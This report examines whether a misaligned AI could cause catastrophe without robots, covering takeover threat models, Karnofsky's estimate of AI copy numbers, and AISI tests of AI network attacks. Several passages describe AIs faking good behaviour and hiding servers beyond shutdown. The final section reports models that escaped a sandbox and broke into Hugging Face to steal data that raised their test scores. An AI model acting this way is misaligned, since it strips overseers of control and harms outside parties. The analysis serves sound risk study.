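# Digital and Physical Channels of Catastrophic Harm from Misaligned AI

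## What digital and physical channels of harm are

Catastrophic harm from misaligned AI is a hypothetical event in which an AI, pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend, kills people on a very large scale or takes lasting control away from them. People who think such an event is possible disagree about how the harm would reach its victims. Some picture a digital channel, in which the AI works through computers to break into networks, move money, interfere with power grids and persuade people to do what it wants. Others picture a physical channel, in which it acts through machines such as humanoid robots, vehicles and armed drones.

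Many of the scenarios that people worry about fit both the digital and robot categories, or neither. Software that opens the valves of a chemical plant uses digital commands to produce a physical effect. An AI that emails a courier can have a parcel delivered without using a robot. A robot arm is a physical object, but it moves on commands sent over a network cable. Outcomes need sorting as well as routes, because a route that could cause a long blackout may be useless for killing everyone.

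### Basic terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. The definition excludes misuse, such as when someone asks an AI for help with a weapon and gets it, because the AI did what its user intended. But misuse and misalignment can cause harm through the same channels. A valve responds to a command in the same way whoever sent it, so attacks by human criminals and armies are evidence about the harm possible through each channel.

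A channel of harm is the route by which an AI's outputs come to injure people or take power from them. Much of the current discussion concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight", and gives creating files, acting on the web and delegating to other agents as examples. An agent consists of a model, the trained program that produces text or other output, and a harness, the surrounding software that turns some of that output into actions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, point out that ability and access vary separately. A weak model may have access to many systems that a strong one cannot use. Access therefore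 matters as much as intelligence to a channel of harm.

An actuator is any device that turns a signal into physical movement or change, such as a valve, a motor, a heating element or the joint of a robot arm. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a machine it controls, such as a robot, vehicle or drone. The industry also uses a looser term, "physical AI". Forlini (2026), writing in *Fortune*, applied it to the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment that the AI company Anthropic released as a preview in August 2026. A microscope that an agent operates through this standard counts as physical AI, though few people would call it a robot.

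### Four kinds of last link

The most useful way to sort channels is by their last physical link, the thing that finally acts on matter or bodies. There are four possibilities:

- **None.** The AI deletes records, empties accounts or copies secrets, and the damage stays in data and money.
- **A connected machine.** The AI sends commands to equipment that people had already attached to a network, such as a pump or a circuit breaker.
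- **A person.** Someone does the physical work because the AI has paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened them.
- **A robot the AI controls.** The AI senses through the machine and steers it from moment to moment.

The word "finally" needs a limit, because a virus is what finally acts on a sick person's body. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates hazard, event and consequence, which provides one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The last physical link is whoever or whatever releases the agent, not the infection, fire or famine that follows.

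Each kind of link has its own limits. A connected machine has to be reachable over a network, and it may have mechanical safeguards that no command can override. A person can refuse, make a mistake or call the police. Robots have to exist in sufficient numbers, and something has to charge and repair them. Victims of purely digital harm can sometimes restore a backup, but Zhu and Cai note that the physical world has no general equivalent. They also warn against treating purely digital actions as harmless, since a cancelled booking or a posted message already changes other people's situation. If someone dies as a result of a digital action, however, a physical link was also involved, such as a nurse who gave the wrong dose because the patient's record had vanished.

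Malware that shuts down a power station is the easiest of the hard cases to classify. Specialists in industrial control systems (the computers that run physical plant such as power stations, waterworks and factories) already distinguish attacks that take control of an actuator from those that don't. *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) classifies stealing data from such a network as a "cyber" attack and gaining control of an actuator through it as a "cyber-physical" one. When malware shuts down the station through an actuator, the last link in the chain of harm is a connected machine. If the malware scrambles only the office computers and the operators shut down the station as a precaution, the power still goes out, but the last link is a person.

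A courier whom an AI hires by email is also a person, whether or not the courier knows that an AI is the employer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) claims that by hiring people, an AI agent gains all of a human's physical abilities, from driving cars to dealing with others face to face. That is true only while those people are willing to do the work. RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Zhu and Cai cite a count of 303 tasks on the site, 99 of which came in through its software channels. Programs posted those 99 tasks, but it is unclear whether a person had the idea for them.

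The hijacked fleet of cars is harder to classify. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls driverless cars robots and lists an attack that makes them crash under physical security, even though the attacker only does the hacking. Here, the classification depends on how the AI uses the cars. They are connected machines if it sends one command that disables the brakes of ten thousand of them, and robots under its control if it watches through their cameras and drives each one at a target. In both cases the AI gets the fleet by hacking and builds nothing, which weakens the reassuring argument that an AI would have to manufacture robots before it could use them.

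Attacks with armed drones can be classified in the same way. Brundage and colleagues define drones as unmanned aerial robots, with or without autonomous decision-making, so the term covers drones with different kinds of control. If the AI pilots the drone, the last link is a robot it controls. If a human pilot fires at people whom the AI has falsely marked as enemies, the last link is the pilot. If the AI only enters a false destination and the drone flies there on its own autopilot, the last link is a connected machine.

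A laboratory can carry out an order through any of the three physical links. If technicians fill the order by hand, the link is a person. If an agent runs the instruments, the link is a connected machine, and a robotic arm that the agent guides by camera is in effect a small robot fixed to a bench. Anthropic says its hardware standard covers microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, so the categories can blur within one laboratory. The early trials still involved people. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Anthropic's model Claude that certain errors came from foam in the protein samples, not software bugs.

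### Two meanings of "digital"

In several of these cases, the AI acts in one place and the damage occurs in another, and writers on security use both to classify attacks. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2017) classifies them by where the damage occurs. An attack is "cyber" if it reaches no sensor or actuator, "physical" if it hits physical components directly, and "cyber-physical" if it reaches them through computers. *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy* (2020) gives more weight to the point of entry, and defines a cyber-physical attack as one that exploits a weakness in the cyber part of a system to affect the physical part. It also names the reverse, a "physical-cyber" attack, in which someone feeds a vehicle's computer a false position by interfering with its motion sensor.

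Either meaning of "digital" can settle the question by definition, without addressing what people disagree about. If the word describes the damage, then every death is physical, and the worst harm cannot be digital. If it describes any action that consists of sending signals, then steering a robot is also digital, and robots no longer count as a physical channel.

In this report, a channel is digital when the AI sends data, messages or money and leaves any physical work to a person or to a machine that runs under its own controls. A channel is physical only when the AI itself controls a robot. Harm to data or money, through a connected machine, or through a person therefore counts as digital. Malware that blacks out a city is a digital channel even though the damage is physical. Harm through people fits less neatly, because an AI that hires people is using their bodies to act. Counting it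 as physical would narrow the digital category.

### Four outcomes and three tasks

"Catastrophe" is also too broad a word. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, and gives as examples several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Those are very different events. Four outcomes need separating:

- **Disruption** is a large failure of services, markets or institutions from which people can recover.
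- **Mass death** means millions of deaths or more, with survivors.
- **Takeover** means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that people can no longer reverse, whether or not people die.
- **Extinction** is the death of every human being.

Takeover is easy to confuse with "loss of control", a phrase with several official and academic meanings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That could happen with one model on one server without affecting the rest of the world. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people can lose control through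 disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. On that view, a failed food supply is a loss of control even if no takeover has occurred.

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, use nuclear war to show how far mass death can be from extinction. The explosions would be unlikely to kill everyone. If extinction followed at all, it would more likely come over a number of years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short. They judge direct extinction from AI to be even less likely than indirect extinction. A direct cause of extinction must be able to reach every person alive, which limits the channels that could produce it. An attack on the power grid, for example, would not directly affect people who live without electricity.

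To bring about one of these outcomes, an AI might have to do up to three jobs, depending on the outcome: gain power, cause harm, and keep itself running. Gaining power means acquiring money, access, allies or authority. Keeping itself running means securing electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually new chips.

| Outcome | Gaining power | Causing harm | Keeping the AI running |
|---|---|---|---|
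| Disruption | Little beyond access to the right systems | Services must fail for a time | People go on doing it |
| Mass death | Enough to obtain a means of killing | Must reach millions | Survivors may do it, if enough remain |
| Takeover | The whole of the matter | Threats may suffice, or nothing at all | People can do it under the AI's direction |
| Extinction | Enough to stop people from responding | Must reach everyone, directly or indirectly | Machines must do it alone, or the AI stops too |

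The best channel may differ for each combination of outcome and job in the table. Persuasion may gain an AI a great deal of power, but it can't repair a turbine. Robots may add little to a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working, but they may be indispensable after an extinction. Losing human workers would not be a problem for an AI whose goals don't depend on its own survival, or for one that is already a self-sufficient AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's term for AI systems with the machinery to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely without humans. People who say that AI needs no robots and people who say that it can't do without them may therefore both be right, about different combinations of outcome and job.

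### The robot uprising in fiction

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R.*, which took it from *robota*, forced labour. The play's robots are manufactured workers who kill most of humanity and in the process lose the secret of how to make more of themselves. The fear of machines taking control is older. Vold and Harris trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines holding "supremacy over the world", and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected them to "take control". Films and television such as *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* later showed robot soldiers, but a good deal of fiction did not. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WarGames*, computers act through the machines connected to them: HAL 9000 kills most of the crew of a spaceship whose systems it runs, and an Air Force computer comes close to starting a nuclear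 war.

Researchers have mostly tried to move away from the robot picture, for two reasons that are often conflated. The first is about the AI's motive. Vold and Harris complain that Hollywood dwells on conscious systems that decide to destroy humans, and the physicist Stephen Hawking held that the real danger was competence, not malice. The second is about the AI's means. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a misconception that a takeover requires robots, since some of the most damaging people in history gained their power with words. The first reason doesn't support the second, because an AI with no hatred of anyone might still find robots useful. The claim that it could do without them therefore needs its own argument.

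## The argument that an AI needs no body

Many people who worry about misaligned AI think that it could cause a catastrophe without robots. They have usually made the case in short replies to sceptics, and few of those replies set out every step. In full, the argument runs:

1. Access: with a network connection, an AI can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer.
2. Reach: actions of that kind can buy, persuade or command physical effects.
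3. Speed: software can multiply and speed up faster than anyone can build robots.
4. So a catastrophe need not wait for robots.

The conclusion is fairly modest. Robots could still be useful to the AI, and the catastrophe could still be unlikely. The argument also assumes the AI's motive and covers only its means. But the conclusion still goes further than the premises, which show only that an AI could quickly bring about some physical effects. Those effects could be as minor as a courier delivering a parcel. To reach mass death, takeover or extinction, the argument also needs a premise of sufficiency, which is that effects bought or commanded in this way can add up to a catastrophe before people stop them. Advocates often leave that premise unstated, and several of the best objections are objections to it.

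### Access and reach

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, treats the fear of robots as a misconception in its undated web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It says a misaligned superhuman AI needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". With one, the AI might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, out-manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand. The institute adds that even if building robots were impossible, a very intelligent and very rich AI could get people to do its work unwittingly by paying or manipulating them.

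This is a strong version of the reach premise because it requires no robots. But the list contains only successes and doesn't explain how an AI would achieve them. Anyone who accepts that an AI can outsmart the markets and out-manipulate world leaders has already accepted most of what a sceptic doubts.

A list of more ordinary tasks supports the access premise better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, gave one in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The tasks, none of which requires a body, are trading shares, opening an email account, hiring freelancers or permanent staff, making a phone call, renting cloud computers and copying source code. Algorithms were already trading shares at the time. None of the tasks requires superhuman ability, so the list doesn't depend on any view about how intelligent AI will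 become.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They state the access premise most plainly in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an answer on the book's website, where they write that an AI with direct use of the internet can do anything a remote worker or hacker could. They suggest that it could extend its reach by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or simply by asking them for help. They also give some early examples. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back, although the model hadn't tried to recruit them. Language models have planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

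The examples show that machine-generated text can get people to go somewhere, but they are weak evidence that it can get people to do anything harder. Going to a parade is free, legal and fun, while the work needed for a catastrophe might be skilled, expensive or obviously criminal.

None of the tasks on MIRI's list requires hands, but whether an AI can do them well enough, for long enough, without getting caught changes with each new model. Even a competent AI would have to borrow or fake the legal name, account history and perhaps reference that employers and banks want from a remote worker. Holden Karnofsky makes one of the most detailed cases for the no-body argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He replies that customers rarely have to appear in person to rent server time, and that human allies could sign whatever needed signing. If so, identity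 checks would make the AI's task slower and riskier but not impossible.

When someone doubts one of these routes, advocates tend to offer others. An AI that can't make money by trading might do freelance work or, if that fails, commit fraud. This is a fair way to argue, because the AI needs only one route that works. But the length of the list makes the case look stronger than it is, because nearly all the routes require computers for the AI to run on, accounts that nobody freezes and some time before anyone notices. A defender who denies the AI those things blocks many routes at once.

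### Copies, speed and hardware

MIRI uses its version of the speed premise to answer the objection that a genius cannot achieve much alone. It suggests that a server farm would be more like "an Einstein per blade" than one colossal Einstein. A blade is a thin computer that slots into a rack, and one rack could hold several villages of Einsteins. New copies would not need to be recruited or trained, and each could pass on what it learned to all the others.

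MIRI also compares the experience a doctor and an AI could gain. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical practice. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison assumes that reading a record teaches as much as treating the patient, which is doubtful for anything the doctor learned by touch or never wrote down.

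A factory has to make each robot, while an existing computer can take on a new copy of a model in the time needed to transfer the files. Once copies fill the available computers, however, their numbers can grow only as fast as people or machines build more chips, data centres and power stations, or as fast as better software fits more copies onto the same chips. The speed premise is therefore strongest early in a crisis, when there is spare computing power.

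Existing robots complicate the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think software limits today's robots more than hardware does. They expect that a sufficiently intelligent AI could take charge of robots by hacking or by deceiving their owners, and that companies might hand over whole fleets. They offer this as an extra reason for worry, but it also narrows the gap that the speed premise relies on, because better software would make existing robots useful about as quickly as it made anything else useful.

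### Karnofsky's headcount

Most statements of the no-body argument assume an AI far more intelligent than any person. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of "cognitive superpowers" such as hacking, manipulation and strategic planning. Karnofsky wanted to show that the danger doesn't depend on such abilities. He argued that even if each AI were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, there might be enough of them to match humanity in numbers and resources.

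His calculation compares the computation needed to train a model with the computation needed to run it. Developers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training would therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is a little over 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies for a year.

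Karnofsky notes that this number of copies is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. He also treats it as a starting point. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, and their number might then reach billions.

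Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI by comparison with biological brains. Karnofsky used the report's figures for an early arrival of such AI, around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run it is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power available in 2036, and roughly the 30th percentile of the training requirement estimated by one of the report's methods. He notes that the report's central assumptions, which put the arrival later, would give an even larger population.

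The result depends only on the ratio of the two inputs, so it is easy to see what happens if they are wrong:

| Assumption | Copies that could run for a year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | About 300 million | 5–10% of the world's working-age population |
| Running a copy costs 10 times more | About 30 million | More than 10 times the US armed forces |
| Running costs 10 times more and training takes 10 times less | About 3 million | More than the US armed forces |
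| Training takes 1,000 times less, running costs unchanged | About 300,000 | More than the staff of Google |

In the last row, faster progress could mean a smaller workforce at first. If human-level AI arrives early and with less computing power than Karnofsky assumed, its developer will have less computing power for running copies. The AI could therefore start with a workforce the size of a large company's rather than a large country's. It would also have more of the world's other computers left to expand into.

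The calculation gives a total amount of work, not the number of AIs running at once. If the training run lasted six months, the same machines could run about 600 million copies at once for the next six months, and could continue for as long as someone paid for the electricity. A person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and a copy could work all 8,760, so each copy might do the work of four people. However, copies of one model share its blind spots. If the model misjudges how a bank will react to a suspicious transfer, every copy will probably make the same mistake, whereas a human workforce of that size would include someone who had worked in a bank.

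The comparison with an army is also slightly misleading, because three hundred million remote workers can plan, write software, do research and talk to people, but they can't hold territory. In his own, more careful analogy, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would probably find that frightening. But those humans would still have to act through something on Earth, so the analogy supports the access premise without strengthening the case for reach or sufficiency.

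### Servers that people can switch off

The largest weakness of the headcount is that a misaligned AI might not control all the copies a developer could run. The 300 million copies run on someone's computers, and the owner can switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs but doesn't find it very comforting. He expects companies to create enormous numbers of AIs because doing so is profitable, and he thinks that AIs with a shared plan would behave well until they could win. Meanwhile they would look for what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could run servers without the risk of a shutdown. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might stay on the company's servers and fake the signs of useful work. If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they might be able to defend a piece of territory openly.

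Karnofsky also writes that a fairly modest property could house a huge population of AIs, possibly underground. This is hard to reconcile with the headcount, which assumes the AIs have all the computing power of a record-breaking training run. A hidden site with a thousandth of that power would hold a thousandth of the copies. The electricity use would also be difficult to hide. Even if each copy ran on about 20 watts, as a human brain does, 300 million copies would draw six gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. AIs might find much more efficient ways to run themselves, as he expects, but until they did, a hidden population would have to be small.

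A small population of AIs may be enough to begin with. Karnofsky considers a world in which people deliberately run human-level AI on only a tiny share of the available computers. He describes the unused computing power with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI, he says, might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some allies and earn money to rent more machines. From outside, this could look like a group of people running a trading business.

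Whether copies of an AI can keep multiplying depends on what each copy costs to run and what it can earn. Suppose that a human-level AI used a thousand times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts. At €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost €6 an hour. Renting chips would add to that, but a copy that could do skilled work might still make enough profit to pay for the next one. If an AI well above human level needed a thousand times more power again, its electricity alone would cost €6,000 an hour, and it would need very lucrative work to cover that. Hijacked home computers would be a poor substitute for a data centre, because the parts of a large model have to exchange data much faster than ordinary internet connections allow. The no-body argument is therefore more plausible for AIs that rent or misuse data centres than for AIs that hide on people's laptops.

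### Hawking's cat

The most general objection is that intelligence is not power. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this argument in a talk in Zagreb, published as *Superintelligence* on his site Idle Words (2016). He said that Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive but could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, even after a career spent studying feline motivation. Cegłowski argued that the example was fair despite Hawking's disability, because an AI would also start without a body and would have to achieve its goals by talking to people. He added that it might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat.

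According to this objection to the reach premise, the AI can send messages, but they won't make anything happen. MIRI's first reply is that an AI that needed a cat moved could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Hawking could have asked anyone in the house to do it. MIRI's second reply is that people, unlike cats, cooperate, follow chains of reasoning and act on abstract ideas, so a stranger can hire, persuade or blackmail them through text alone.

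This answers the example convincingly. Hawking could control the cat without its consent as long as a person who could physically handle it agreed to help. But the traits that make people easier to persuade than cats also make them more dangerous to the persuader. People who distrust a persuader can warn others, look up who sent a message or arrange for someone to disconnect the persuader's power supply, none of which a cat can do.

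Cegłowski's second example is a cat belonging to Albert Einstein, whom he described as burly. He argued that Einstein could use force, but that his intelligence wouldn't help him much and the cat might hold its own. If the example works, having a body doesn't give an intelligent being much control either, so it weakens the case that robots would be dangerous as much as it weakens the argument that an AI needs no body. MIRI replies that Einstein could train the cat with rewards if he had the time.

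The third example was Australia's campaign against emus in the 1930s. Soldiers with machine guns mounted on vehicles tried to cull the birds but were frustrated when the birds scattered. Even an organised, well-armed group can fail against less intelligent opponents, which counts against the claim that intelligence is enough to win. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have worked out how to alter male mosquitoes so that they father only sons, who also father only sons, until the species runs out of females.

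The reply shows that intelligence can win in the long run, but not that an AI would get a long run. The emus could not stop Australia from trying again, whereas people who notice an AI's failed first attempt may shut it down before it can make another, though copies elsewhere might survive. The pest-control examples also relied on people to make the traps and release the mosquitoes, using industries that took generations to build. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute says people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, but people also had spears, guns and cages. An AI would have to get equivalent tools through the people and machines already in the world.

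### The crime boss in prison

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of crime bosses who have run their empires from prison, which fits an AI better than any animal does. Such a prisoner can't visit a warehouse or threaten anyone outside in person, and the authorities know who he is and try to control his communications, yet people carry out his orders. This is good evidence for the reach premise, because the limits on the prisoner resemble those on an AI that can only send messages.

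The example of a crime boss who runs his organisation from prison is less helpful for understanding how an AI would get started. The boss usually built his organisation before his arrest. His lieutenants have known him for years, expect him or his friends to reward loyalty, and have seen what happens to people who betray him. An AI with no history would have to create that trust or fear from nothing, by paying well, impersonating someone whom people already obeyed, or offering something else they wanted. It would have some advantages over the prisoner, such as the ability to hold thousands of conversations at once. The example shows that someone can use power without being physically present, but whether an AI could gain that much power in the first place is still unknown.

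### Robots, regulation and adoption

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that the idea of an all-powerful machine intelligence distracts from real problems of digital governance. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which announced an earlier version of the article, listed three connected fallacies in predictions of AI doom. Two are the beliefs that machines can have a general intelligence like ours and that they have human-like goals and an instinct for self-preservation. The third, which bears directly on the argument that an AI needs no body, is the assumption that superior computing ability brings control over physical resources.

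According to Georgia Tech's January 2026 summary of the article, Mueller argues that an AI would need physical capabilities such as robots, a power source and the infrastructure to maintain itself before it could get beyond human control. A data centre alone "would need human intervention to become omnipotent". The claim that an AI would need robots challenges the reach premise, but it doesn't address the claim that people could do the physical work. Advocates of the no-body argument agree that human intervention would be necessary, and they expect the AI to buy it or obtain it by deception. The need for power and maintenance is a more serious problem for their argument, especially if the AI's plan involves killing the people who provide both.

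The argument also doesn't require an AI to be "omnipotent." MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to another critic, Ernest Davis, points out that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has obvious limits. An AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the same sort of advantage over people. The physical limits on computing that Mueller mentions would therefore matter only if they prevented an AI from becoming more capable than humans, or as capable and much more numerous.

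Mueller also argues that if a machine does something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. His example is an AI that was playing a boat-racing video game and found that it could score more points by going round in circles than by winning the race, which he regards as a fault in the scoring system. This argument bears on sufficiency because reprogramming gives people a way to stop the harm before it grows. It fits the boat game reasonably well, since the fault was visible and the program had no means of hiding it. In Karnofsky's scenario, however, AIs fake good behaviour until it is too late to correct them. Mueller would presumably say that this scenario relies on the second fallacy he describes, giving the machine human motives, in which case the disagreement is no longer about bodies.

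Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different difficulty in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to world-changing technologies like electricity and the internet rather than to a rival species, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they distinguish three stages. Invention produces a new method, such as a better language model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion is the slow social process of adopting it. They place most advances in generative AI so far in the invention stage.

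This counts against the speed premise. A developer may be able to copy a model in minutes, but its influence on the economy grows only as fast as organisations change how they work. Narayanan illustrates the delay in slides published by the World Bank. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, which implied a gain in labour productivity of less than one percentage point. Those figures are already old for such a fast-moving field, but a gap between trying a tool and relying on it is common.

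*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems logically right, though it leaves open how much the delay would protect people.

The delay would make the most difference to Karnofsky's first scenario, in which companies hand over so much work that AIs run large parts of the economy. If adoption takes decades, people have decades to notice problems and change course. The delay would matter much less to an AI that needed only some rented servers and a few helpers, because it wouldn't have to wait for businesses to adopt the technology. Slow adoption also affects robots, which companies have to buy, install and maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give good reasons to doubt that an AI catastrophe would be quick, but few to think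 that robots would cause one before AI without a body does.

### How much the argument covers

The plausibility of the sufficiency premise depends on what the AI is trying to do. Karnofsky defines defeat as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His AIs start without bodies and gain money, allies and property through ordinary remote work, but in many of his examples they have factories, drones and robots by the time they are ready to attack. The exceptions are biological weapons and the infiltration of so many computer systems that the AIs can disable or control most other people's equipment. Bostrom's best-known scenario, which Cegłowski quotes to mock it, also ends with actuators, in the form of microscopic factories that produce nerve gas or mosquito-sized missiles.

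Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to describing a catastrophe with no robots at any stage. They think a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. This claim is much narrower than the access premise, which covers every remote job in the world, and it depends on how much such assistants could achieve and whether anyone would stop them.

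## Control of computers and networks

An AI without a body would need computers to run on, and it might also want other people's machines for the money, secrets or equipment they control. An intruder can get a company's bank details from an office computer that is far too small to run a large AI model. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers with little human help. There is much less evidence that an AI could keep control of those computers once their owners noticed, or move itself to machines where its developer couldn't switch it off.

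### Amodei's warning

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a group of computers that an intruder has infected and controls together, usually without their owners' knowledge. A persistent one survives attempts to remove it. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, although Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* reported the figure only as billions. He expected the damage to keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

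Amodei's warning is conditional. He imagined a swarm of agents about as misaligned as those that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, but more capable. He presented this as a worry rather than a forecast, and it is still untested because the period he named runs from March to September 2027. He has interests on both sides. His company, Anthropic, sells AI, and he acknowledges that people have accused it of hype, but his essay argues for slowing down the whole industry, including Anthropic.

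Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a very large disruption, but it would be a step towards takeover only if the AI kept control of the machines. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, was more cautious than Amodei. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), the report found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk unusually ambiguous. Most of the evidence on hacking by AI agents is newer than the report.

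### Simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into networks. One test uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

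A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation centred on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. The April version had got stuck in that simulation's ordinary office network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and the institute's later post put the figure at 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference of one completion means very little, and even the rise from three to six could partly be luck. But models from two companies could now finish The Last Ones, which no model had done before April.

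Long attacks can become practical quite suddenly because small improvements in a model's reliability at each step compound. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. To finish 32 steps 30% of the time, a model must succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). To finish 60% of the time, it needs about 98.4%. In an operation of 100 steps, the same two success rates would give completion rates of about 2.3% and 20%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step makes the operation about nine times more likely to succeed. These numbers are only illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry one.

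AISI also measures progress by how long the same tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the institute doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend. The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

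If the 4.7-month trend continued, the tasks AI can complete would become 2.4 times longer in six months and almost six times longer in a year, the period in Amodei's warning. AI that can carry out a 20-hour attack today could by then carry out one that would take a person about three working weeks. That could be enough to take over a larger company, but it falls far short of controlling the internet. The warning therefore depends heavily on many agents working at once, which these tests don't measure.

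The simulated networks were also easier to attack than real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had told the models to attack and given them access to the network. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities. Some of them point out that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of tests. That is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was special, but it is little reassurance about safety, because it suggests that a second model has similar abilities.

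The more important limitation for the question of takeover is that each simulation ends when the model gains control, so nobody tries to remove it afterward.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*, which draws on reporting by *Time*, says OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on hacking exercises in a sandbox, a set of computers meant to be cut off from everything else. The models found a flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, might hold material about the test. They broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

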